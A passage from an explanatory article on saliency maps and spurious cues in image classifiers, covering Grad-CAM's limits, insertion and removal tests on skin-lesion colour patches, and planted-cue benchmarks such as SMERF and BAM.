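The averaging step can make the map understate a patch that affects the score in only one place. Suppose the network's later layers give the patch filter a weight of 4 in the corner and 0 everywhere else. The score is the same as before, but the average slope, and so the value in the corner of the map, is now 4/49, or about 0.08. The patch's share of the total falls from 83 per cent to 9 per cent. This cannot happen in networks that average each filter's responses over the grid before computing the scores, because all positions then have the same weight.

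Grad-CAM is also coarse. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 pixels. The 20 by 20 pixel patch fits inside one cell but fills only 39 per cent of it, and the map cannot show which part of the cell the patch fills. To overlay the map on the photograph, a program enlarges it by interpolating between the centres of the cells, so the bright spot fades out only about 48 pixels from the image's edges and covers almost six times the area of the patch. If the patch lies where four cells meet, it can brighten all four. A paw or a ruler next to the patch would fall under the same spot. Some networks have smaller cells. Selvaraju and colleagues report a 14 by 14 grid for VGG, an older design, which gives cells 16 pixels wide.

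### Which class and which sign

All of these methods explain one chosen output, and a classifier has several. Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a dog and a cat together. Grad-CAM highlighted the cat when they chose the score for "tiger cat" and the dog when they chose the score for "boxer". (Some methods that alter the backward pass gave almost the same picture for both.)

The choice matters because the prediction depends on the difference between scores, and the patch can change that difference in more than one way. In the table, *a* and *p* have their original meanings, and *p* = 1.

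| What the patch does | Dog score | Cat score | Dog minus cat | Patch's contribution to the dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "dog" | *a* + 4*p* | 0 | *a* + 4*p* | 4 |
| Lowers "cat" | *a* | −4*p* | *a* + 4*p* | 0 |
| Raises both | *a* + 4*p* | 4*p* | *a* | 4 |

The classifiers in the top two rows give identical predictions and probabilities on every photograph, but a map of the dog score highlights the patch for one and does not highlight it at all for the other. In the bottom row, the map highlights the patch even though it has no effect on the prediction. *Not Just A Black Box* identifies this last problem and suggests subtracting the average of an input's weights over all classes from each of those weights. The patch then gets a value of 2 in each of the top two rows and 0 in the bottom row.

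Switching Grad-CAM to the cat score does not reveal a patch that works by lowering that score, because the patch's weight for "cat" is −4 and Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight regions that lower a class's score.

An engineer could explain the probability of "dog" instead of its score, because the probability takes every class into account. However, the probability saturates, which means its slopes shrink as it nears 100 per cent. If the cat score is 0, the toy model gives a 99.2 per cent probability of a dog with the patch and 69 per cent without it, and the slopes are about 26 times smaller with the patch than without it. Most programs rescale each map to its own brightest pixel, so the picture would not show this difference.

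The sign of a value also means different things in different methods. A negative gradient at a pixel means brightening the pixel would lower the score. The black patch has a gradient of −4 although it is evidence for "dog", because lightening it would weaken that evidence. Smilkov and colleagues make the same point about a dark ball on a bright background. They found that ImageNet maps were clearer when they showed only the absolute values of the gradients. Simonyan and colleagues also took absolute values, and kept only the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

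When a map measures contribution, the sign of a pixel's attribution shows whether the pixel supports the class or counts against it. Ancona and colleagues object that absolute values hide this. If a patch lowers the cat score by 4, an absolute map for "cat" shows the same bright corner as if the patch had raised the score by 4. Published definitions differ on whether to keep the sign. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines its version of gradient times input using the absolute value of the gradient, so a patch with a positive pixel value gets a positive result whether it raises or lowers the score.

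The way a map is displayed can also change how bright the patch looks relative to the object. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping pixel values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme values can leave the rest of a map almost black. A patch of 400 pixels occupies 0.8 per cent of a 224 by 224 image. In the earlier example, where the patch pixels were 200 times as bright as the dog's, they would all be above the cap, and the cap would be at the level of the dog. The map would then show the dog and the patch as equally bright.

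### Where, but not what

Even a perfect contribution map shows only a location and an amount. Three classifiers could each add 4 to the dog score for the orange square in the corner of the engineer's photograph, one because it responds to the colour orange, one to square outlines, and one to anything that differs from the background. Their maps could be identical at the resolution of Grad-CAM, but the classifiers would respond differently to a blue square, an orange circle or a coffee stain.

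A finer map sometimes hints at whether the patch's shape or colour matters to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades damage to the retina. They found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. By the same reasoning, a bright outline around the orange square might suggest that its shape matters. But Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying by the input can copy edges from the photograph into the map even if the underlying gradient has none. Separate maps for red, green and blue could give some indication of whether colour matters, but merging the channels into one value per pixel loses this information.

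In a similar case, Selvaraju and colleagues needed evidence beyond the map to identify the cue. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network could have been using any of several cues there, including gender, age, hair length and headwear. They inferred that it was using gender because it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses, and because 78 per cent of the doctors in the training images were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Retraining supported this inference. When they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

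## How can one test whether the classifier depends on the patch?

To test whether a classifier depends on the patch, the engineer can change only the patch in the photograph and run the classifier again. The network's weights stay the same, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the edit. This test doesn't require a saliency map.

### Inserting and removing the patch

An insertion test adds the patch to photographs that lack it, to see whether the patch can override the animal in the classifier's decision. A removal test takes the patch out of photographs that have it and fills the gap with something plausible, to see whether the classifier's correct answers depended on the patch.

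Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, summarise an insertion test with a spurious score. It is the share of images, among those the classifier does not already assign to the patch's class, that switch to that class when the experimenter adds the patch:

spurious score = P(prediction with patch = *j* | prediction without patch ≠ *j*)

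Here *j* is the class that the patch accompanies in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every planted cue they tested. The condition after the bar excludes the classifier's ordinary mistakes, such as malignant lesions that it misses even without the patch.

A second measure is the mean absolute change in predicted probability:

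(1/*n*) Σ |P(*y* | *x′*) − P(*y* | *x*)|

where *x* is an original image, *x′* is the same image after the edit, *y* is its correct class, and the sum runs over *n* images. This measure counts changes that are too small to alter a prediction. It ignores their direction, so an experimenter also has to report how many images moved towards the wrong class.

The two measures can differ sharply, even for the best possible classifier in the version of the dog-and-cat example where 5 per cent of the cats have a patch. Adding a patch raises the probability of a dog from 0.6 to 68 per cent for a photograph of a cat-like animal, and from 32 to 99.4 per cent for a dog-like one. Every prediction switches from "cat" to "dog", so the spurious score is 100 per cent, while the mean change is 0.67.

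If the animal's appearance alone gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time instead of 90, adding the patch to a cat-like animal would raise the probability of a dog from 0.1 to 28 per cent, which is not enough to change the classifier's answer. The spurious score would therefore be zero, but the mean change of 0.28 shows that the classifier still uses the patch.

### Moving and recolouring the patch

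A saliency map may not show whether a classifier responds to the patch's colour or its shape, but changing one property of the patch at a time can. If a blue square has the same effect as an orange one, the classifier does not depend on the patch being orange. If the effect disappears when the square moves to another corner, the effect depends on position.

In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues systematically tested the effect of a patch's position on a network that decides whether a traffic photograph contains a car. They looked for small regions that suggested "car" without showing one, such as a piece of kerb or some rubbish bins. They copied each region into each cell of an 11 by 18 grid over the same photograph, one cell at a time, and counted how many of the 198 resulting images the network misclassified. Because the regions came from the photograph, their colours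 and textures were natural, although their new surroundings might not be.

*From What to How* (2025) reports a colour test. The experimenters trained a simple classifier on the output of a network for skin-lesion images, and suspected that it treated a red or pink tint as evidence against melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. When they increased the red in the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. Testing both classes showed that the edit made the classifier more likely to answer "not melanoma", instead of simply making it worse.

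### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

The fullest test of a real coloured patch comes from dermatology. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin-lesion images. Many of the benign lesions have large elliptical patches beside them, which the group describes as colour calibration charts. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trace the patches to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed them next to healthy lesions.

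| | With patch | Without patch | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | 8,973 | 10,325 | 19,298 |
| **Malignant** | 0 | 2,506 | 2,506 |
| **Share malignant** | 0% | 19.5% | 11.5% |

In this collection, a patch is conclusive evidence that a lesion is benign. The absence of a patch is only weak evidence of cancer, because more than half of the benign images also lack one. Its absence multiplies the odds of malignancy by 1.87, which raises the probability from 11.5 to 19.5 per cent.

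A classifier that had only the patch to go on would therefore be no more accurate than one that always answered "benign", which would be right for 88.5 per cent of the images. But using the patch would reduce its average cross-entropy loss from 0.36 to 0.29, so training still favours learning it. The data contain no malignant lesion with a patch, so no training example contradicts the link between patches and benign lesions, and an ordinary test set drawn from this collection cannot show what the classifier would do with such an image.

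Nauta and colleagues used VGG16, a standard pretrained network, and trained only its final layers on 80 per cent of the images. They counted a lesion as malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy was at least 0.4, choosing a threshold below 0.5 to catch more cancers.

For the removal test, they erased the patches by inpainting, in which a second network fills a marked area with plausible pixels. They trained this network only on photographs without patches, so it would learn to draw skin. They also enlarged the marked areas, because the existing outlines sometimes left a coloured rim from which the network might have redrawn the patch.

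Removing the patches raised the predicted probability of malignancy for 99.7 per cent of the patched benign images. The mean absolute change in probability was 0.268. The change pushed 21.1 per cent of the images across the threshold to "malignant", so specificity, the share of benign lesions classified as benign, fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The classifier was therefore using the patches, but it could still classify most of these lesions correctly without them.

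For the insertion test, the group cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of the 492 malignant test images. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier labels malignant, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The mean absolute change was 0.462.

The paper reports that predictions changed for 69.5 per cent of the malignant images that the classifier had first got right. Its other figures imply that this is a percentage of all 361 malignant images. The classifier recognised 320 of them before the patch was inserted and 69 afterwards, a loss of 251, which is 69.5 per cent of 361. As a share of the 320, the loss is 78 per cent, which is the spurious score at the 0.4 threshold.

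Inserting a patch had a much larger effect than removing one, as the counts in the table suggest. Insertion adds evidence that was conclusive in the training data, whereas removal leaves the classifier with the lesion and a weak hint of malignancy. An experimenter who ran only the removal test would have seen about a fifth of the predictions change and might have underestimated the danger to a patient whose melanoma had a patch beside it.

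### Did the editing itself change the predictions?

Editing an image can change a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the patch, so Nauta and colleagues first tested the inpainting on random ellipses in images that had never contained a patch. Most probabilities hardly changed, though sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870. In the images where they changed a lot, the inpainting had often covered part of the lesion. In a few, it had erased ruler markings, which are more common beside malignant lesions and may be another shortcut.

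They then checked whether the inserted patches lowered the probability of malignancy by hiding something important. In the same malignant images, they inpainted exactly the area each patch had covered with skin. If the covered pixels had been important, the probability should have fallen similarly. It stayed close to its original value, so the patches caused the large drops, not the loss of what was underneath.

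This control does not test the effect of pasting. An inpainted area blends into the skin around it, while a pasted object may have an unnatural edge or different lighting. Pasting in a same-sized piece of skin from another photograph would have helped to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of pasting.

### The classifier retrained without patches

Other researchers had penalised attribution on the patches. Nauta and colleagues instead removed the patches from the training images by inpainting and trained a new classifier on the inpainted images, so it had no opportunity to learn that a patch means "benign". The new classifier passed the removal test easily but did surprisingly badly on the insertion test.

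| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Specificity, before and after removal** | 0.999 → 0.788 | 0.999 → 0.993 |
| **Mean absolute change, removal** | 0.268 | 0.044 |
| **Sensitivity, before and after insertion** | 0.886 → 0.191 | 0.839 → 0.512 |
| **Mean absolute change, insertion** | 0.462 | 0.206 |

The probability of malignancy fell in 93.4 per cent of the images. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier's predictions are unreliable because the patch is unfamiliar to it. This is plausible, but unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the probability mostly fell, since erratic predictions should have moved in both directions.

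The layers that the group did not retrain may explain this. They had learned from everyday photographs, in which large coloured shapes help to identify objects, and presumably still responded to such shapes. No photograph in the new training set contained a patch from which the final layers could have learned to ignore this response. Whether the response shifted the output towards "benign" or "malignant" could then have been an accident of what else those layers had learned.

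Penzel and Denzler obtained a different result with the same kind of patch. They fine-tuned four pretrained networks on skin images without patches and four on images in which half of the benign lesions had one. They then blended patches into ten photographs of melanomas, and the networks trained without patches barely reacted. The two studies used different networks, training methods and ways of inserting the patches, so it is unclear which difference matters. Penzel and Denzler chose only melanomas that both kinds of network had classified correctly, and ten photographs are too few to estimate how often a patch changes a prediction.

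An insertion test needs a comparison, as the retrained classifier shows. Its spurious score is about 39 per cent, although its training data contained no link between patches and benign lesions. That score and the other classifier's 78 per cent both lie between the cut-offs for "normal" and "spurious" used by Adebayo and colleagues. The difference between the classifiers is better evidence of a learned shortcut than either score alone. The cause makes no difference to a patient with a patch beside her melanoma, however, because the retrained classifier would still miss almost half of such cancers.

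### Testing on data with a different correlation

The engineer can also change how often the patch appears with each class in the test set, without editing individual photographs. If the classifier relies on the patch, its accuracy should fall when the patch and the class are uncorrelated, and fall further when the correlation is reversed.

Penzel and Denzler ran such a test with fur colour. They used a model that interprets both images and text to make two more versions of a cat-and-dog collection, one with only dark cats and light dogs and the other with only light cats and dark dogs. A network trained on dark cats and light dogs correctly classified 93.9 per cent of new images of the same kind, 69.4 per cent of the original photographs and 45.8 per cent of the images of light cats and dark dogs. A network trained on the original photographs scored between 89 and 93 per cent on all three.

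When an image contains several cues, accuracy can fall to zero. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks on small pictures of cats and dogs with a corner patch, a tint, a border and faint stripes, each matching the label 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 99.2 per cent on test images with the same correlations, but zero on the worst combination of cues.

Comparing a classifier's results on existing photographs with and without a patch can be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Nauta and colleagues' original classifier recognised 99.9 per cent of the benign lesions with a patch and 53.7 per cent of those without, a gap of 46 points. Yet inpainting the patches lowered the 99.9 per cent figure by only 21 points. If the inpainting removed every trace of the patch, then more than half of the gap has some other cause.

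The retrained classifier confirms this, since it had a gap of 41 points between the same two groups although it had never seen a patch in training. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the lesions in the patched photographs are more clearly benign. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) adds that these lesions consistently appear at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify. Editing the same photograph avoids this difficulty because only the patch changes.

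### More realistic edits

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to make the edits cleaner or to find out how far one can trust them. Instead of making a single before-and-after comparison, Penzel and Denzler raise the opacity of the patch in small steps, record the predicted probability at each step, and average the size of the slopes. This can show whether the classifier reacts to a faint patch or only above some opacity threshold, and the experimenter can look at every intermediate image.

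The average slope was between 9 and about 500 times as large for networks trained on patched skin images as for networks of the same design trained without patches. Three of the four patch-trained networks also changed their average prediction from melanoma to benign. The fourth, a vision transformer, reacted less and did not cross the threshold.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses pictures without a lesion, so the added cue cannot cover one. The experimenters suspected that the models treated blue and purple pen marks, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, as a sign of cancer. They generated pictures of bare skin and drew the marks on them. This isolates the effect of the marks, but bare skin is an unusual input for a model meant to classify lesions, and the marks might matter less beside a real lesion. The suspicion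 is reasonable, since Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite an earlier study in which surgical skin markings reduced the specificity of a certified network from 84.1 to 45.8 per cent.

Image generators can also make edits that cut and paste cannot. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) used a generator to redraw a marked area around the eyes in portraits with glasses, then measured how much a network's prediction changed. The glasses fit the face and its lighting, so the change is less likely to come from an unnatural edge. But a generator can also add new evidence to the image. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) replaces parts of an image with plausible content, and limits the replacement to half of the image because larger edits often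 just add another object.

Generated edits can change more than the intended feature. Rahman and colleagues built a generator with separate controls for seven features of skin lesions, such as pigmentation, and measured what each control did. The pigmentation control changed the measured amount of blue-whitish veil, a different feature, more than it changed pigmentation. If this control changes a classifier's output, the cause could therefore be the veil rather than the pigmentation.

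They also ran the test on 18 classifiers that they had trained on randomly shuffled labels, and found statistically significant responses there too. So statistical significance is a poor criterion, because a network can respond consistently to a visible change without having learned that the change predicts anything. The size of the response was more informative. After adjusting for differences in the scale of their scores, the real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly to the pigmentation control as the ones trained on shuffled labels.

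Alavi reports two further ways in which an edit can mislead. First, it may fail to change the feature. On photographs of birds, an automatic checker accepted edits that were supposed to swap land and water backgrounds, but only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted edits did so. When the background has not been swapped, an unchanged prediction is little evidence of whether the classifier uses it. Second, an edit may change the object. When Alavi included an edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class, the test flagged it along with the genuine shortcuts. Only a separate inspection of 50 edited images showed that all of them were invalid.

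Alavi recommends comparing each edit with a placebo of the same kind. For example, a swap from land to water would be compared with a swap from one land background to another. When he used simple pixel changes as the comparison instead, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos as shortcuts. It confirmed none when the comparison was of the same kind, although he made this change after seeing the first results. To test an orange square, an engineer could paste in a square of ordinary background for comparison.

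### When other cues hide the patch

A classifier that relies on several cues may give the same answer after one of them changes. Suppose that eight independent patches each favour "dog" by 19 to 1 when present and "cat" by 19 to 1 when absent. If all eight are present, removing one reduces the odds of a dog from 19⁸ to 19⁶, which is still about 47 million to one. The prediction stays the same and the probability barely changes. But the difference between the dog and cat scores falls by 5.9, just as it would if there were only one patch.

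Alavi found the same problem in trained networks. With eight cues in the images, counting changed predictions revealed no shortcut in three of five training runs, but measuring the difference between the class scores revealed all eight. The engineer should therefore record the scores as well as the predictions and probabilities.

If an image has two patches, such as orange squares in two corners, covering one may not change even the scores, because the other can be enough to keep the output at its maximum. The engineer has to remove both at once, so she has to suspect both.

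Most of these tests require an engineer to suspect a particular cue first, so they don't help one who has not noticed the orange square. *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) offers a partial solution for small images. The researchers planted a square in pictures of clothing, at a position that depended on the class. They then exchanged regions of four by four pixels between a picture of a trainer and 50 pictures of shirts, at each of 49 positions. The network's certainty fell most when the exchange removed the planted square, so the researchers could have found the square without knowing where it was.

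The exchange sometimes had little effect because the piece of shirt that replaced the square was also bright. This kind of search would also struggle with a cue that covers the whole image, such as a tint, or with a large patch if any remaining part of it is enough for the classifier. Delzer and Bender describe another approach. A program searches for a small, realistic change that reverses the prediction, and a person then judges whether the changed feature ought to matter.

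## How well do maps locate a patch that the classifier is known to use?

An experimenter can score a map only if she knows what it should highlight. In a planted-cue benchmark, she trains a classifier that has to use a known region of the image and checks that it does. That region serves as the ground-truth mask, and she measures how much of the map falls inside it. Because the classifier is known to use the planted cue, a map that doesn't highlight it is wrong.

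### Why the object is the wrong standard

A common alternative, the pointing game, compares the map with a box a person has drawn around the object. For the engineer's classifier, it would wrongly give zero to a map that marked the orange square and full marks to one that outlined the dog. *AttributionLab* (2023) attributes such mistakes to confirmation bias, in which people see a map highlight the object, assume that the network uses the object, and conclude that the map is correct. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) add in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that the pointing game is unreliable for classifiers that have learned spurious correlations, which are the ones people most need maps to expose.

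Other evaluations remove the pixels a map marks brightest and measure how much the prediction changes. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this fails when either of two cues is enough to sustain the prediction. Removing a cue that the map correctly marked would then barely change the prediction, so the map would get a bad score.

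### Forcing the classifier to use the patch

Even a perfect correlation between patch and class does not guarantee that a classifier uses the patch, since it might recognise the animals instead. Zhou and colleagues weaken that alternative by changing the labels. They keep each photograph's label with probability *r* and otherwise switch it to the other class. Then they add a mark, such as a watermark, to every photograph whose new label is the positive one. A classifier that ignores the mark can expect an accuracy of at most

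max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

so any accuracy reliably above this comes from the mark.

With *r* = 0.5, the engineer would label each photograph "dog" or "cat" by coin toss and put an orange square on every "dog". About half of the "dogs" would be cats. On 200 test photographs, a classifier that ignored the squares would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting at least 60 per cent right, and less than a one in 10⁴³ chance of getting 95 per cent right.

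The mask also has to include places where the absence of a cue could indicate the class. If one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom, a classifier can identify the second class by the missing watermark at the top. A map that highlights the top edge of such an image is then correct, even though there is no watermark there. Zhou and colleagues therefore include both edges in the mask for every image.

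### How to score the map

The usual score for overlap is intersection over union (IOU). It first reduces the map to its brightest pixels, often as many as the mask contains:

IOU = |*B* ∩ *G*| / |*B* ∪ *G*|

Here *B* is the set of brightest pixels and *G* is the mask. If 300 of the 400 brightest pixels fall inside a 400-pixel patch, the two sets share 300 pixels and cover 500 in total, so the IOU is 0.6. Kim and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as correct. When the two sets are the same size, this requires more than two-thirds of the brightest pixels to lie inside the patch.

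IOU ignores everything below the cut-off. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a map gives every pixel of one object a value of 1 and every pixel of a smaller object a value of 0.8. The first object uses up all the places among the brightest pixels, so it scores 1 and the other scores 0, although anyone looking at the map would see both. The attribution share keeps this information by adding up the values themselves:

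share = Σ |*R*ᵢ| inside the mask / Σ |*R*ᵢ| over the whole image

where *R*ᵢ is the value the map gives to pixel *i*. In the same example, the first object has 75 per cent of the total and the second has 24 per cent.

Another option is to take a fixed percentage of the map's pixels, starting with the brightest, and count how many lie inside the patch. Google PAIR uses the top 0.5 per cent. The highest possible score depends on the size of the patch. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 0.5 per cent is 251 pixels, which would all fit inside a 400-pixel patch. The top 10 per cent is 5,018 pixels, so only 8 per cent of them could lie inside the patch, even with a perfect map.

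The share of attribution that falls in a region also depends on the region's size. If a map's values are random, a region that covers 40 per cent of the image receives about 40 per cent of the attribution. A score therefore means little without the size of the region, and scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

### Watermarked cats

In an essay with a simple example using cat-and-dog classifiers, Google PAIR squared the gradient at each pixel, which reduces noise and discards the sign. It scored the maps separately for cats and dogs, with and without a watermark.

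| Test photographs | All training cats had a watermark | Half of the training cats had one |
|---|---|---|
| **With a watermark** | Most of the brightest pixels are in the watermark | Dogs mistaken for cats: most are in the watermark |
| **Without a watermark** | Less concentrated, and a few maps miss the corner | Cats mistaken for dogs: very few maps mark the corner |

Whether the engineer finds the problem could therefore depend on which errors she examines. If she made maps only for the misclassified cats, she would probably see nothing unusual in the corner. Maps of the misclassified dogs would highlight the watermark, because those photographs contain it.

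The essay also describes a case where occlusion failed to locate the watermark. The map marked the corner when the boxes were large, but not when the grid was finer, because each small box left the rest of the watermark visible.

### One box or several objects

The watermark can decide the answer by itself, but Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called SMERF to study decisions that depend on several objects. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random places on a black background. An image may contain the letter A, the letter B or no letter. It may also contain a large box (10 by 10 pixels), a small box (4 by 4), both or neither, which makes 12 types of image. They labelled the images according to seven rules and trained a separate network on each rule.

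| Rule | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the large box is present |
| 2 | Whether the letter is A or B |
| 3 | Whether both boxes are present |
| 4 | The large box if the small box is present, otherwise the letter |
| 5 | The small box if the large box is present, otherwise the letter |
| 6 | The letter if the small box is present, otherwise the large box |
| 7 | The letter if the large box is present, otherwise the small box |

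Rule 1 is the closest to the engineer's case, with the large box corresponding to the orange square. Some types of image differ in only one object, so the group could check that a network had learned its rule by testing it on new images of every type. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent on each type and usually close to 100.

The group tested ten attribution methods, or fifteen including variants. Their main score was the attribution share, and they called a result a success if more than half of the attribution fell on the objects that determined the class. The large box covers 2.4 per cent of the image, so a random map would fall far below this threshold.

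When one object determined the class, most methods placed more than half of their attribution on it, on average. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and two methods that alter the backward pass (deconvolution and guided backpropagation). Even among the other methods, only a variant of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline image, succeeded under both single-object rules on every type of image that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. The more objects an image contained, the less attribution went to the relevant one, even though the rule was the same.

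The black background probably helped some methods. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give black pixels exactly zero, however noisy the gradient is there. The plain gradient does not, and noise across thousands of background pixels can easily outweigh the signal from a box of 100. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the networks still classified at least 93 per cent of the images correctly. But every method's share was now far below half on at least one type of image, even under the single-object rules.

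When several objects determined the class, the average share fell for every method. It barely reached half for integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. It fell further for Grad-CAM and for DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with a method from game theory for dividing credit. No method had an average IOU above 0.5. The only success on every type of image under any of the five rules that involve several objects was by one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, under rule 3.

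Rule 5 produced some of the clearest failures. Most methods succeeded on images with a small box and no large one, where the letter determines the class, but failed on images with a large box, where the letter is irrelevant. For 13 of the 15 variants, the worst image type was a large box with the letter B. Most of these variants gave the letter more attribution than the box, so an engineer would have concluded that the network was using the letter.

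A toy model shows how integrated gradients can make this kind of error. Let *t* be the strength of the letter and *b* the strength of the box, and let the output be the smaller of *t* and 1 − *b*. The letter counts only if the box is absent. When both are fully present, the output is 0. Removing the letter leaves the output at 0 and removing the box raises it to 1, so a correct map would mark only the box.

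Integrated gradients follows a path from a black image, so both objects are faint at the start. The smaller of two terms determines the output. This is the letter's term in the first half of the path and the box's term in the second half. The letter gets an attribution of 0.5 and the box gets −0.5, so a map of absolute values shows them as equally important.

Kim and colleagues also compared integrated gradients maps of the same image for networks that had learned different rules. Nearly every object was bright in every map, including the relevant ones, so a viewer could not have told from the maps which rule a network had learned.

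The result does not seem to be limited to one small network, since average and worst-case scores also fell on two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, when several objects mattered. Training networks to resist small changes designed to mislead them improved the scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad under the single-object rules, but it did not prevent the fall when several objects mattered.

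Under rule 1 in SMERF, an image belongs to the other class if it has no large box. The missing box could have been anywhere, so a correct map has no particular region to highlight, and the group left such images out of this score.

### Birds with random labels

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark does cover the absence of a cue, because it defines the region for both classes. It also uses photographs, with 1,200 pictures of each of several easily confused bird species. The group trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species. For each pair, they assigned the labels at random and altered part of each picture in one of the two resulting classes, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. Seventy per cent of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent, which they could do only by using the alteration.

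The group compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM with two methods that repeatedly hide parts of the image. LIME hides different segments and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. SHAP estimates each part's average contribution over the possible orders of adding the parts.

None of the five methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent there when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture. A random map would have scored 40 per cent, so SHAP was about halfway between random and perfect. Its score depended strongly on the kind of alteration. Of the five kinds, a watermark is the most like a coloured patch, and several of the group's tests gave their clearest results on watermarks, so the average may understate how well SHAP finds a patch.

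The maps often marked a watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network learns to detect the watermark and otherwise gives the other answer by default. Methods such as LIME have a further difficulty because they work by hiding parts of the picture, which can easily remove a watermark but does not create one.

They also tracked the networks during training. A network whose accuracy on these labels rises must be relying more on the alteration, so the altered region's share of the map should also rise. That share rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations, which suggests that changes in the map do not reliably indicate changes in reliance.

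Making the watermark more visible also had a limited effect. When the group enlarged the watermark's text, SHAP gave the region a larger share of the attribution, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent increase. Even SHAP's improvement is of limited use to an engineer, because she most needs help with faint marks she would not notice herself.

In their last experiment, the researchers kept some connection between the labels and the species, so a network could use both the bird and the alteration. The correct share was therefore no longer 100 per cent. To find a reasonable range, they used the Shapley value, which averages a cue's contribution to accuracy over the possible orders of adding the cues.

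For a perfect classifier, adding the altered region first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Adding it after the rest of the picture raises accuracy from at most *r* to 1. The average of these gains is at least (1.5 − *r*)/2. Both cues together contribute 0.5, so the altered region should get at least

(1.5 − *r*)/2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 − *r*

of the total. If 90 per cent of the labels still match the species, for example, the region should get at least 60 per cent.

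With watermarks, SHAP's share fell as *r* rose, as expected. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on pictures that contained the watermark. Neither pattern appeared for the other alterations. A map explains a single prediction, so one could dispute whether it should match a division of credit for accuracy over a whole data set. This objection does not affect the first experiment, where only the alteration predicted the labels.

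### Comparing maps from two classifiers

It is often hard to say how much attribution a cue should get, but easier to say which of two classifiers uses it more. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built their benchmark, BAM, around such comparisons. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for each combination and 100,000 in all. Each object was a third to a half the size of the scene.

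They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked what each depended on.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The object classifier therefore depended on the object and the scene classifier on the scene. The object's region should be much brighter on the object classifier's map than on the scene classifier's, so Yang and Kim scored each method by the difference in that region's average brightness. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the pixel-based methods, followed by SmoothGrad.

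A second experiment is closer to the coloured-patch case. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers, adding a dog to every image of bamboo forests for the first, to those of one more type of scene for the second, and so on up to all ten types. The dog identified bamboo forests perfectly in the first training set and became less informative with each added scene type, until it was uninformative in the tenth. The table shows the percentage of bamboo forests that each network recognised with and without the dog.

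| Types of scene with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With the dog** | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| **Without the dog** | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

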